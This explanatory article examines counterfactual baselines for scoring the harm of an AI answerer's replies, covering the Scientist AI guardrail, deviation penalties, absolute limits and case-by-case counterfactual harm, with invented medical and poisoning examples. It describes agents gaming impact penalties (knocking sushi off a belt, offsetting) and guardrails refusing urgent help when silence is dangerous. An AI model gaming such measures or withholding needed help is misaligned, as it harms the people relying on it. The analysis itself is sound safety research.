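# Counterfactual baselines for measuring the harm of an AI's answer, and the offsetting incentive

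## What it means to measure an answer's harm against a baseline

In AI safety, a counterfactual baseline is an alternative course of events that researchers compare with the one in which an AI system acted, to separate the system's effects from what would have happened anyway. Much of the work on these baselines concerns agents that move about in an environment and may break things there. The same idea applies to an *answerer* (an oracle, in the older literature), an AI system that only answers questions. The harm is then less direct, because it comes through the *asker*, the person or group that asks the question and acts on the answer.

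The harm an answer does depends on what the asker does with it and what the asker would have done otherwise, and the text of the answer contains neither. For example, an AI might tell a doctor to "give 10 milligrams twice a day". If the doctor prescribes something else, the answer has little or no effect. If the doctor follows it, the drug may save the patient or kill them. Even a death would not show that the answer did harm, since the patient might have died sooner without the drug. For the same reason, knowing whether an answer is true is not enough to tell whether it is harmless or deadly.

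Philosophers who study harm have arrived at much the same structure. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, examines accounts on which an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than in some contrast case, the baseline. His example Slow Decline shows why the past is a poor baseline. A disease makes a patient feel worse and worse, and a doctor's treatment slows the decline without stopping it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the disease caused this, and the treatment helped. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. The contrast case is then a world that never occurred. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the resulting view, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is harmful overall for a person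 if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world without the event than they are as a result of it.

Philosophers disagree about which counterfactual world to use as the baseline. Immerman favours the one in which the agent does nothing to the person concerned. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this proposal fails when an agent does several things at once, as an AI answering many people ordinarily does. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default value to the comparison, so whether an event counts as harmful depends heavily on that value and on the choice of utility function. Alastair Norcross holds that, fundamentally, no acts really harm, which *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes in defence of the standard account. Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) objects that in most ordinary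 cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm.

Someone who builds a filter for answers can avoid part of this problem, because a predictor can assign a probability of harm to each of two scenarios whether or not there is a fact about how a particular patient would have fared. But the resulting number describes the predictor's model of the world, including its mistakes. The designer also still has to specify a baseline, because the measure subtracts the baseline's probability of harm from the answer's.

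### The harm event and four baselines

The *harm event* is the outcome that the designers have named as harmful and whose probability or count they compare. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI predictor with no stake in what its predictions bring about. They leave the designers to state the harm event in ordinary language, and the mathematics takes it as given. Bengio and colleagues call this choice normative and very difficult, and they think a specification of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

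The *baseline* is the alternative course of events. Four of them matter for answers:

- The no-answer baseline is the world in which this one question gets no answer.
- The default-answer baseline is the world in which this question gets a specified standard answer, such as the usual treatment.
- The inaction baseline is the world in which the answerer has been silent from the start of its deployment.
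- The stepwise baseline is the world in which the answerer gave all its earlier answers and is silent at this turn.

For a first and only question, the no-answer, inaction and stepwise baselines describe the same world. They differ once there are other answers, because someone then has to decide whether to include the effects of those answers in the comparison. Bengio and colleagues use two baselines. Their filter compares releasing a prediction with withholding only that prediction. To limit the risk of the system as a whole, they compare the entire deployment with a policy of never answering.

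In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which discusses penalties for side effects, Vika (2020) explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and that it serves to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If someone dies while the system is switched off, that death is not part of the system's impact. A terrible baseline can therefore still be legitimate, and an answer can score well against it while leaving the asker badly off.

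To write the comparison down, let do(A) mean "the answerer gives answer A, all else being as it was". The notation comes from causal modelling, where an intervention forces a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022, *Counterfactual harm*). Everything upstream of the answer stays the same, and everything downstream (the asker's reading of it, the decision, the drug) follows in the normal way. In the version that Bengio and colleagues use, the intervention fixes the output for a single question and leaves the rule for all other questions unchanged.

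The notation distinguishes intervening to give an answer from observing that it was given. Health ministries ask about quarantine when an epidemic has already begun, so finding far more deaths after the answerer gave quarantine advice than in months when it gave none is not evidence that the advice did harm. Unlike observing the advice, intervening to give it provides no evidence about the past, so Bengio and colleagues require that an intervention on the predictor's output change only its estimates of future events.

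### An outbreak

The following example, including its figures and arithmetic, is invented. A hospital has 1,000 patients with an infection and asks an answerer what to do. If the answerer says nothing, 200 patients die in spring, and another 20 (2.5% of the 800 survivors) die in autumn. If the answerer gives answer A, which describes a treatment, the hospital uses it. Then 40 patients die in spring, and the same 2.5% of the 960 survivors die in autumn.

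| | Deaths in spring | Deaths in autumn | Total deaths | Alive after autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 200 | 20 | 220 | 780 |
| Answer A | 40 | 24 | 64 | 936 |

The autumn column shows four more deaths with the treatment than without it, because more people are still alive when autumn begins. The treatment does not make autumn more dangerous for anyone.

### Two scores

A *deviation penalty* charges for any difference from the baseline world, good or bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build penalties for reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn from rewards) out of two separate choices, a baseline state and a measure d of the distance from it. They subtract the penalty from the reward for the task:

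total reward = task reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

The factor β sets how heavily a deviation is penalized. Some tasks require disruption, so the penalty must be large enough to deter needless damage but small enough to allow those tasks. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking the vase in its shortest path. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

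For a single quantity x that the designers track, the simplest deviation penalty for an answer a is

D(a) = | x(do(a)) − x(baseline) |

Let x be the number of patients alive after autumn. Then D(A) = |936 − 780| = 156. If the designers instead track deaths in each season and add up the absolute differences, the penalty is 160 + 4 = 164. Either way, they penalize the answerer for saving people.

*Excess harm* is harm with the answer minus harm under the baseline. Write N for the expected number of harm events (a probability serves equally well):

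raw excess harm: E(a) = N(do(a)) − N(baseline)

clipped excess harm: E⁺(a) = max(0, E(a))

If the harm event is death by the end of autumn, E(A) = 64 − 220 = −156, meaning that A prevented 156 deaths. Clipping raises the score to 0, which shows only that A added no deaths on balance. Both scores depend on the choice of harm event. If the designers had chosen "death in autumn" instead, the excess would be 24 − 20 = 4, and a treatment that saves 156 lives would count as harmful.

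Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice between penalizing all changes and penalizing only losses as independent of the other design choices. Their own measure penalizes only reductions in how easily the agent can reach other states of the world. A related measure, attainable utility, is based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals. It takes the absolute difference, so it penalizes gains too.

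Bengio and colleagues measure clipped excess harm in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harm event. This scale stretches differences near 0 and 1. A rise in the probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69, while a rise from 50% to 50.1% adds about 0.004, though both are a tenth of a percentage point. A filter that uses log-odds can therefore be strict about rare disasters without blocking every answer that affects an event with a probability near 50%. In the outbreak, a patient's risk of death falls from 22% to 6.4%, a change of about −1.42 in log-odds, which clipping again sets to zero.

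All of these scores compare totals, so they don't show whether the 64 patients who die with answer A are among the 220 who would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues define a case-by-case measure, counterfactual harm, that addresses this question.

### From a description to an incentive

A system can use a score as a *veto*, withholding an answer whose measured harm is too high, or for *selection*, picking the candidate that scores best. The filter of Bengio and colleagues is a veto that replaces a prediction with a "no prediction" symbol whenever the clipped rise in log-odds reaches a threshold α. The threshold has to be above zero in practice, because clipped scores never fall below zero and, on the paper's definition, a threshold of zero would block every answer, including A. The veto treats all answers that pass the same way, whether they save 156 people or describe the weather.

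Bengio and colleagues also allow selection at another point in their design. A published forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a price prediction moves the market, so they ask that a released prediction still match the predictor's own estimate once its release is taken into account. Several different predictions can pass that test. The surrounding program may then choose the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm, provided it uses explicit and audited criteria. They keep this choice separate from training, which may teach the predictor to answer questions about consequences but must not favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about.

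A veto can act partly as selection. If a program drafts answers until one passes the veto, the answer it gives is selected partly by its score, and the score has more influence the more drafts the program can make.

This matters because a score that is harmless as a description can do damage when an agent has to act on it. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a simulated sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it if it arrives. An agent has to reach a goal square, and it can do so in the same number of steps with or without knocking the dish off the belt. If its impact is measured by comparing the present with the starting state, the measure correctly records that the sushi is gone for good once the human has eaten it. But an agent that has to keep the measure low does best by taking the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. This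 is the same fault that produces the wrong verdict about the doctor in Slow Decline, because a comparison with the past counts changes against the agent that the agent did not cause.

Without the penalty, the bad option of knocking the sushi away earned the same task reward as the good option. This is *indifference*. With the penalty, the bad option scored higher, which created an *incentive* to choose it. Indifference may do no harm, and Krakovna and colleagues report that the agent without a penalty behaved well in the restaurant. But nothing in the score prevented it from behaving badly, since the outcome of a tie depends on how the candidate options are generated and how the program chooses between them.

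The outbreak shows both. Silence scores 0 on every measure. A also scores 0 on clipped excess harm, so a program that selects by this score alone has no incentive to save the 156. The deviation penalty creates an incentive to keep quiet, since A scores 156 on it. Only raw excess harm favours the treatment. Yet a score that rewards reductions in harm can also be earned in other ways, such as pre-emption, in which an answer prevents harm that the asker would have caused under the baseline. A deviation penalty also creates an incentive for offsetting, in which an answer adds a further effect to cancel its first and move the total back towards the baseline.

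Indifference is much easier to overcome than the deviation penalty, because any bonus for usefulness, however small, breaks the tie in favour of A. To overcome the penalty, the reward for giving A has to exceed 156β, and the required reward grows with every additional life the treatment saves.

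## Comparing with silence: the no-answer baseline

Bengio and colleagues designed their filter for a proposed system called Scientist AI, in which a trained predictor only assigns probabilities to statements. The predictor cannot refuse to answer, so refusals come from a separate program around it, the guardrail, which uses the no-answer baseline. LawZero, the nonprofit that is developing the system and where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, writes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the predictor could also examine the responses of other AI systems and block those that may cause harm. The answer being tested may therefore be a single probability or a chatbot's advice to a patient.

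### The rule for a single answer

Before releasing an answer, the guardrail obtains two estimates from the predictor. One is p₁, the probability of the harm event if the system releases the answer. The other is p₀, the probability of the same event if the system returns no prediction. Both take account of the context, which includes the background to the question and, if the designers want it, a record of earlier questions. The score is the clipped rise in log-odds from p₀ to p₁:

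score = max(0, logit p₁ − logit p₀), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guardrail withholds the answer if the score reaches the threshold α.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Subtracting the logarithms of two odds gives the logarithm of their ratio, so the guardrail withholds an answer that multiplies the odds of harm by e^α or more. Bengio and colleagues leave the value of α to the designers and advise a conservative choice, because the estimates may be wrong. If the designers choose ln 2, or about 0.69, the guardrail withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm.

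In the outbreak, 22% of the patients die if the answerer says nothing. Imagine two further answers, B and C, which describe worse treatments than A. If the hospital follows B, 25% of the patients die, and if it follows C, 40% die (these figures, like all the worked numbers in the examples that follow, are invented). With the death of a given patient as the harm event, the scores are:

B: ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.10 + 1.27 = 0.17

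C: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.22/0.78) = −0.41 + 1.27 = 0.86

The guardrail releases B and withholds C. But B kills 30 more of the 1,000 patients than silence does, and its score is nowhere near the threshold. A treatment that left 360 patients dead would still pass. The extra harm that a given α allows depends on how likely the harm was to begin with:

| Probability of harm with silence | Probability at which the guardrail withholds (α = ln 2) | Difference in percentage points |
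|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 22% | 36.1% | 14.1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A threshold that is strict for a rare catastrophe can thus be very lax for people who are already seriously ill. To stop B, the designers would need a separate threshold of about 0.16 for a patient's death.

The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so Bengio and colleagues limit the probabilities to between ε and 1 − ε, for a small fixed ε. The guardrail therefore can't detect changes outside that range. If the harm event is "at least one patient dies", its probability is almost exactly 1 with silence, with B and with C. All three become 1 − ε, the scores are zero, and the guardrail releases even C. At the other end, if ε is one in a thousand, an answer could raise the probability of a pandemic from one in a billion to one in a thousand and still score zero. The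 designers need an ε smaller than any risk they care about, and a harm event that isn't already nearly certain.

When the wording of the harm event is ambiguous, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to average over several readings. Suppose the harm event is "serious injury" and the predictor assigns a 30% probability to a broad reading that includes hearing loss. On the narrow reading, the probability of harm is 1% with or without the answer. On the broad reading, it is 11% with the answer and 1% without. The weighted averages are 4% with the answer and 1% without, the score is 1.42, and the guardrail withholds the answer. A single hazardous reading can be enough for a refusal even if the predictor assigns another reading a higher probability.

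### What the subtraction achieves

Subtracting p₀ keeps background harm out of the score. If a nurse asks the answerer about tomorrow's weather during the outbreak, each patient has a 22% chance of dying whether or not the forecast arrives. The difference is zero, so the guardrail releases the forecast. The measured risk is also zero in any other case where nothing the system says can affect the harm event. Bengio and colleagues note that, because of the subtraction, they need no assumption about how likely the harm is in the first place.

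Subtraction also cancels some of the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor overestimates the danger of the infection and gives twice the true odds of death in both scenarios, the two errors cancel. An error in only one scenario stays in the score at full size.

Silence's score of zero in the outbreak also comes from the subtraction. When the AI doesn't answer, p₁ and p₀ are the same number, so the score would be zero even if everyone in the hospital died.

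### When silence is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a setting in which withholding an answer is the conservative option, since by default nothing happens when the system abstains. They write that the appropriate threshold requires a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky.

One of their illustrations comes close to that limit. They imagine Scientist AI as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with severe mental-health harm to a number of initially healthy users as the harm event. The harm would build up over many conversations, as successive replies made the users more vulnerable. A healthy user loses little if the guardrail blocks a reply, but a user in the middle of a suicidal crisis may lose a great deal. Treating a blocked reply as the safe option would therefore be a mistake for the users most at risk.

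An urgent poisoning question has the same structure. A parent writes that a toddler has swallowed some of a grandparent's heart tablets and asks what to do. If the system returns nothing, the parent loses time looking for advice elsewhere, and the child has a 10% chance of dying. A good answer tells the parent to call emergency services at once, which cuts the risk to 2%. A poor answer lists symptoms to watch for before calling, which cuts it to 8%.

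If the predictor estimates these risks correctly, the guardrail releases either answer, because both are better than silence. So it doesn't automatically block help in an emergency, but it also doesn't protect against the poor answer, which leaves the child four times as likely to die as the good one does. The more dangerous silence is, the easier it is for a bad answer to improve on it.

The problem gets worse when the predictor is wrong. Suppose it estimates the risk with the good answer at 20% instead of 2%. The score is ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.81, so the guardrail withholds the answer and the child's risk stays at 10%. If silence were safe, the asker would only lose a useful answer, but here the child's risk of death is eight percentage points higher than it would be with the answer. Designers who lower α to be careful make such refusals more common. This can happen even if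 the predictor has no hidden aims, and LawZero says that its safety argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining in safety-critical uses when the predictor is very uncertain. That advice depends on the same assumption. The facts are usually uncertain in an emergency (the parent may not know how many tablets are missing), so a system that abstains whenever it is uncertain will give no answer when people most need one.

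Designers can make the assumption without noticing when they word the harm event. If they choose "a child dies after following the system's advice", the probability with silence is zero by definition, because there is no advice to follow. If ε is one in a thousand, the good answer scores 3.0, far above the threshold, even though it reduces the child's risk of dying from 10% to 2%. The event has to describe what happens to the child, regardless of whose advice led to it.

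A threshold for emergencies would have to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful releases. The simplest rule releases an answer whenever p₁ is below p₀, with no margin on either side, but it would still release the poor answer. The alternative is to use something other than silence as the fallback. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail which vets an agent's actions needs a conservative default action or policy for when the proposed action looks riskier. For the parent, a fixed message with the emergency number could serve the same purpose.

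### An absolute limit on harm

A guardrail can also work without a baseline. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rejecting an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit C, whatever would have happened otherwise. This rule is easy to confuse with the Scientist AI guardrail, which LawZero describes as withholding any answer that "it judges to be too risky". That sounds like an absolute limit, but the formal definition measures the increase in risk compared with silence.

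The two rules can give opposite verdicts. With C at 5% and α at ln 2:

| Answer and harm event | Probability with silence | Probability with the answer | Absolute limit | Comparison with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A (a patient dies) | 22% | 6.4% | Withhold | Release |
| Weather forecast for the hospital (a patient dies) | 22% | 22% | Withhold | Release |
| Treatment C (a patient dies) | 22% | 40% | Withhold | Withhold |
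| Help with growing a pathogen (an epidemic follows) | 0.001% | 1% | Release | Withhold |

The absolute limit blocks treatment A because 6.4% of the patients die, although 22% would die without it. It even blocks the weather forecast. But it allows the help with the pathogen, which makes an epidemic about a thousand times more likely but leaves its probability under 5%.

Designers could deal with the last case by setting a lower limit for epidemics. They could also raise the limit for hospital deaths to 25%, which would allow treatment A and the forecast but not C. But they would choose 25% because they know that 22% die anyway, so the limit already depends on a baseline. On a ward where only 1% of patients would otherwise die, the same limit would allow an answer that raised the death rate to 24%.

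Combining the rules doesn't settle the conflict either. If the guardrail withholds any answer that fails at least one test, it blocks treatment A. If it withholds only answers that fail both, it allows the help with the pathogen.

An absolute limit makes more sense in the setting where Bengio and colleagues tested it. In their simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns about their payoffs by trying them. A payoff above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Nothing explodes unless the agent acts, so the probability of harm without an action is zero and the total probability of harm equals the excess. The choice between a total and an excess matters only where harm also has other causes, as in a hospital.

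The absolute limit has the advantage of needing only one estimate, since nobody has to predict what the asker would do without an answer. The 2024 proposal also includes a way to make that estimate cautiously. It uses an imaginary committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the members average their predictions, the others can outweigh the one member who correctly foresees a disaster. If they go by the most alarming prediction instead, they can't underestimate the true risk, though they may greatly overestimate it.

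The guardrail considers only theories that remain plausible given the data, so that far-fetched ones don't cause it to block everything. It ranks theories by their posterior probability (how credible each is given the evidence) and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the fraction is small enough, the true theory stays in this set with high probability. When it does, the highest estimate of harm in the set is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

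In 10,000 simulated episodes of up to 25 steps, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action when the set of theories was large, so there were few explosions but little reward. A guardrail that averaged over theories allowed no explosions when C was low, but many when C was higher. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions at a limit of 10%, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Small increases in risk over silence can add up in the same way, which is why the Scientist AI proposal also measures harm over the whole deployment.

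If the guardrail rejected all ten options, the episode ended, and this didn't count as an explosion. The experiment can therefore measure the reward lost through caution, but not the harm caution causes when doing nothing is dangerous.

A guardrail can apply this kind of caution to the increase in the probability of harm over silence, as well as to an absolute limit. If the true theory is in the plausible set, the true increase is no larger than the largest increase any theory in the set predicts. But the guardrail has to calculate the increase within each theory before taking the largest. Suppose one theory puts the probability of harm at 10% with or without the answer, and another puts it at 9% with the answer and 1% without. Subtracting the highest estimate for silence from the highest estimate for the answer gives 10% − 10%, or no increase. But under the second theory the answer raises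 the log-odds of harm by 2.28, so a cautious guardrail should withhold it.

The same caution can do harm when applied to the poisoning question. Suppose the predictor assigns 90% probability to a theory under which the child's risk of death is 2% with the advice, and 10% to a theory under which the tablets are of an unusual kind and the risk with the advice is 40%. Under both theories, the risk is 10% if the AI stays silent. The average risk with the advice is 5.8%, so a guardrail that averages across the theories releases the advice. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory withholds it, because under that theory the advice raises the risk from 10% to 40%. Withholding the advice leaves the child with a 10% risk instead of an average risk of 5.8%.

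### What counts as no answer

The comparison also depends on what the asker experiences when no answer comes. In the Scientist AI design, "no prediction" is itself an output, with its own bit in the system's response, so p₀ describes the world in which the system returns that output. Depending on the interface, the asker could see a blank screen or a refusal, and neither is the same as a world in which they never asked.

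The parent of the poisoned toddler might do something different in each case. Faced with a blank screen, the parent waits and tries again, and the child's risk is the 10% assumed so far. If the system says at once that it can't help, the parent calls someone sooner, and the risk is 5%. A parent who had never thought of asking an AI would have called the emergency services straight away, for a risk of 3%. Now take an answer that leaves the risk at 7%:

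| Meaning of "no answer" | Risk without an answer | Score of the 7% answer | Verdict (α = ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | 10% | 0 | Release |
| A visible refusal | 5% | 0.36 | Release |
| The parent never asked | 3% | 0.89 | Withhold |

The answer and the threshold are the same in all three rows, but the verdict changes. The third row also shows that silence scores zero only because it is compared with itself. Compared with a world where the parent never asked, a visible refusal scores 0.53 and a blank screen scores 1.28, which is over the threshold. A guardrail that could return only a blank would then have no acceptable option.

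Once someone has asked a question, the guardrail can't undo that, so it should decide whether to answer by comparing the answer with what the asker will actually see if it withholds one. The world in which nobody asked matters for a different decision, whether to offer the service to worried parents at all. If designers estimate p₀ from people who never used the system, they will have the wrong figure for deciding whether to answer.

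A visible refusal can also give the answer away. Suppose someone who wants to make a poison asks whether a certain recipe works. The guardrail would release a "no", because it is harmless, and withhold a "yes". An asker who knows this will take a refusal to mean "yes".

The leak also affects the score. Suppose the probability that the asker goes on to poison someone is 2% after a "yes" and 0.5% if the asker has learned nothing. Compared with a silence that reveals nothing, "yes" scores 1.40, and the guardrail withholds it. But if a refusal is nearly as informative as a "yes", the probability after a refusal might be 1.8%. The score then falls to 0.11, and the guardrail releases the answer because refusing would hardly help. Once askers discover that the system does say "yes", they stop interpreting a refusal as "yes". The probability after a refusal drops back to 0.5%, and the guardrail starts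 withholding the answer again.

Designers can break this cycle by having the system refuse every question about whether a poison recipe works, whatever the true answer is. The asker then learns nothing about the recipe from a refusal. But the system also has to refuse when the answer is a harmless "no", even if the asker is a worried parent who wants to know whether two cleaning products under the sink are dangerous together.

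## Comparing with a default answer

In the poisoning example, a guardrail that compares answers with silence releases the list of symptoms to watch for. If the designers instead compare the list with a standard answer, "call emergency services at once", the guardrail withholds it. The child's risk of dying is 8% with the list and 2% with the standard answer, so the list's score is ln(0.08/0.92) − ln(0.02/0.98) = 1.45.

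The default-answer baseline amends the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Joel Feinberg helped to develop in the 1980s and Justin Klocksiem defended in 2012. That account usually compares an act with its absence. Richens and colleagues let whoever asks about harm specify what the agent would have done instead. The alternative might be giving a placebo when the question is about a drug's harm, or following the standard clinical policy when it is about the harm of a negligent decision.

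### Harm case by case

Let U(y) be how good an outcome y is for the person, and let ā be the default answer. If the answerer gives answer a and outcome y follows, the counterfactual harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a and y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have led to. Suppose a patient follows the answer and dies. The death is evidence about the patient, who may have had an allergy, for instance. The formula takes a patient of that kind, replaces the answer with the default, and records how much better off the patient would have been. If the patient would have been no better off, the case counts as zero. Averaging h over the outcomes that an answer may lead to gives its expected harm before anyone acts on it. Benefit, b, is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

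Clipped excess harm also replaces negative values with zero, but only after adding up the values for all patients. Counterfactual harm does this for each patient before adding, so one patient's rescue can't cancel another's death.

Richens and colleagues show the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. If answer 1 recommends treatment 1 and answer 2 recommends treatment 2, 80% of patients recover either way, because half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway.

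To find out who would have lived without treatment, Richens and colleagues give the patients three independent traits. Half are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The patients who die after answer 1 are resistant and not robust (0.4 × 0.5 = 20%), so they would all have died anyway. The patients who die after answer 2 are the allergic ones, and half of those are robust. Answer 2 therefore kills 10% of all patients who would have lived with no treatment. The benefits follow from the same traits by simple arithmetic:

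| Per 100 patients | Recover | Live, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The two answers result in the same total deaths, 30 fewer than silence. They differ only in the last two columns, which depend on the assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. This assumption is hard to check because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

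In each row, the benefit minus the harm equals the gain in survivors: 30 − 0 for answer 1 and 40 − 10 for answer 2. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds (their Theorem 1):

E[U(a)] − E[U(ā)] = E[b] − E[h]

This is because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for any number z, so each person's gain or loss goes entirely into one of the two columns. A program that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for equal extra benefit, and it has no reason to prefer answer 1.

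To change that, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time, with a weight λ, which gives the *harm-penalized utility*:

V = U − λh

If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and λ is 1, answer 1 scores 80 per 100 patients and answer 2 scores 70. If only 10% of patients were allergic to treatment 2, 90 would recover and 5 who would have lived untreated would die. Answer 2 would then score 90 − 5λ, which is higher than answer 1's score if λ is below 2.

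Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Near the optimum, a lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while lowering the average effect by only 2%, so in this model a program that ignored harm would cause much more of it for little extra benefit.

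Penalizing harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A program that penalizes variance never makes the trade. Depending on the size of the penalty, it rescales the investment or cancels it, because the variance includes losses that Alice would have suffered anyway. A program that penalizes harm, with "leave the investment alone" as the default, never cancels. It multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below about 12, and makes the trade when λ is higher.

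A simpler rule, which adds a penalty for every death that follows treatment 2, would produce the same caution only while the facts stayed the same. If the allergy came to affect only patients who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody, but the rule would still penalize its deaths. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any score that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. As long as outcomes matter to the person and there are at least two alternatives to the default, the outcomes of the actions can change so that the best-scoring action does needless harm, meaning that another action would be at least as useful and less harmful. With the harm-penalized utility, the best-scoring action never does needless harm, provided that λ is above zero and the program has the right causal model.

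*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the definition to the harm that an AI system's own model of the world predicts from its decisions, relative to a baseline decision.

### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues treat the choice of default as part of the question and offer no method for making it. A statement about how well a drug works likewise has to specify what the drug is compared with. The context often makes the comparison obvious. If a patient dies after treatment 1 and someone asks whether the treatment was harmful, they usually mean harmful compared with no treatment, and the answer is no.

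But suppose the guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives the patient nothing. The natural default is then treatment 1, which would have saved 30% of all patients (60% of the half who die untreated), so the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.3. A passing stranger has no such duty, so the stranger's default is no treatment. The harm of the stranger doing nothing is therefore zero, although the patient is in the same position.

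The guidelines don't always supply the default, either. If they require treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, the harm is zero compared with what the doctor was supposed to do, because the doctor followed the guidelines. Richens and colleagues think that someone who asks whether the treatment harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment, which gives a harm above zero.

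The choice of default answer makes a large difference in the outbreak example. Let D be the standard advice, which leads to 120 deaths in spring and 22 in autumn. Let E be a weaker answer, which leads to 160 deaths in spring and 21 in autumn.

| | Total deaths | Excess over silence | Excess over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 220 | 0 | 78 |
| Answer E | 181 | −39 | 39 |
| Answer D | 142 | −78 | 0 |
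| Answer A | 64 | −156 | −78 |

E prevents 39 deaths compared with silence but leads to 39 more deaths than D. Someone who wanted to release E could therefore defend it by choosing silence as the default. A critic of D, the standard advice, could instead choose A as the default, because D leads to 78 more deaths than A.

A better default doesn't by itself make the guardrail strict. E scores only 0.29 in log-odds against D, so a guardrail with a threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69) still releases it. Answer B, which leads to 250 deaths, scored 0.17 against silence but scores 0.70 against D, so it now narrowly fails.

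Under this baseline, giving no answer counts as a harm of 78 lives, or 0.53 in log-odds. If the designers lower the threshold to 0.2 to block E and the guardrail shows a blank screen in its place, 220 patients die instead of 181. A guardrail that uses D as its baseline should therefore give D whenever it withholds another answer.

The default can also be bad. If the standard advice were C, which leads to 400 deaths, B would seem to save 150 lives, even though more patients would survive if the answerer said nothing. A designer can catch this by first comparing the default with silence.

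### When failing to help counts as harm

The stranger and the negligent doctor are a case of what philosophers call the omission problem. In the standard example, Alice thinks of giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on a plain reading of the comparative account, her decision harms him. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him.

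Richens and colleagues resolve this by making "no gift" the default. Alice's action then matches the default, so the harm is zero whatever Bob wants. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* makes the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and almost always gets them, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one.

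In all these examples, the verdict depends on what the person was entitled to expect, which the formula doesn't specify. When an AI is asked a question, the verdict likewise depends on whether the asker has a claim to an answer. A hospital that tries a free chatbot out of curiosity is like Bob hoping for a present, but one that has paid for the service, and no longer employs its own infection specialists because of it, is more like Bob at the shop counter. In the second case, it makes sense to count the 78 lives lost through the AI's silence as harm.

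This makes a default answer a different kind of baseline from silence. To use silence, a designer only needs to estimate what would happen without an answer, but choosing a default answer D also means deciding how much help the asker is owed.

### A default level of well-being

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who wrote *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set the default differently. They specify how well off the person should be, instead of what the agent would have done. On their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

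- The person ends up below the default level of utility.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In the golf example, the default level is having no clubs, so Bob never falls below it. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the default level or the best outcome an alternative would have produced, whichever is lower. Suppose the customary tip on a restaurant bill is $20 and a customer has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $5, she does the waiter no harm, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would be harmless.

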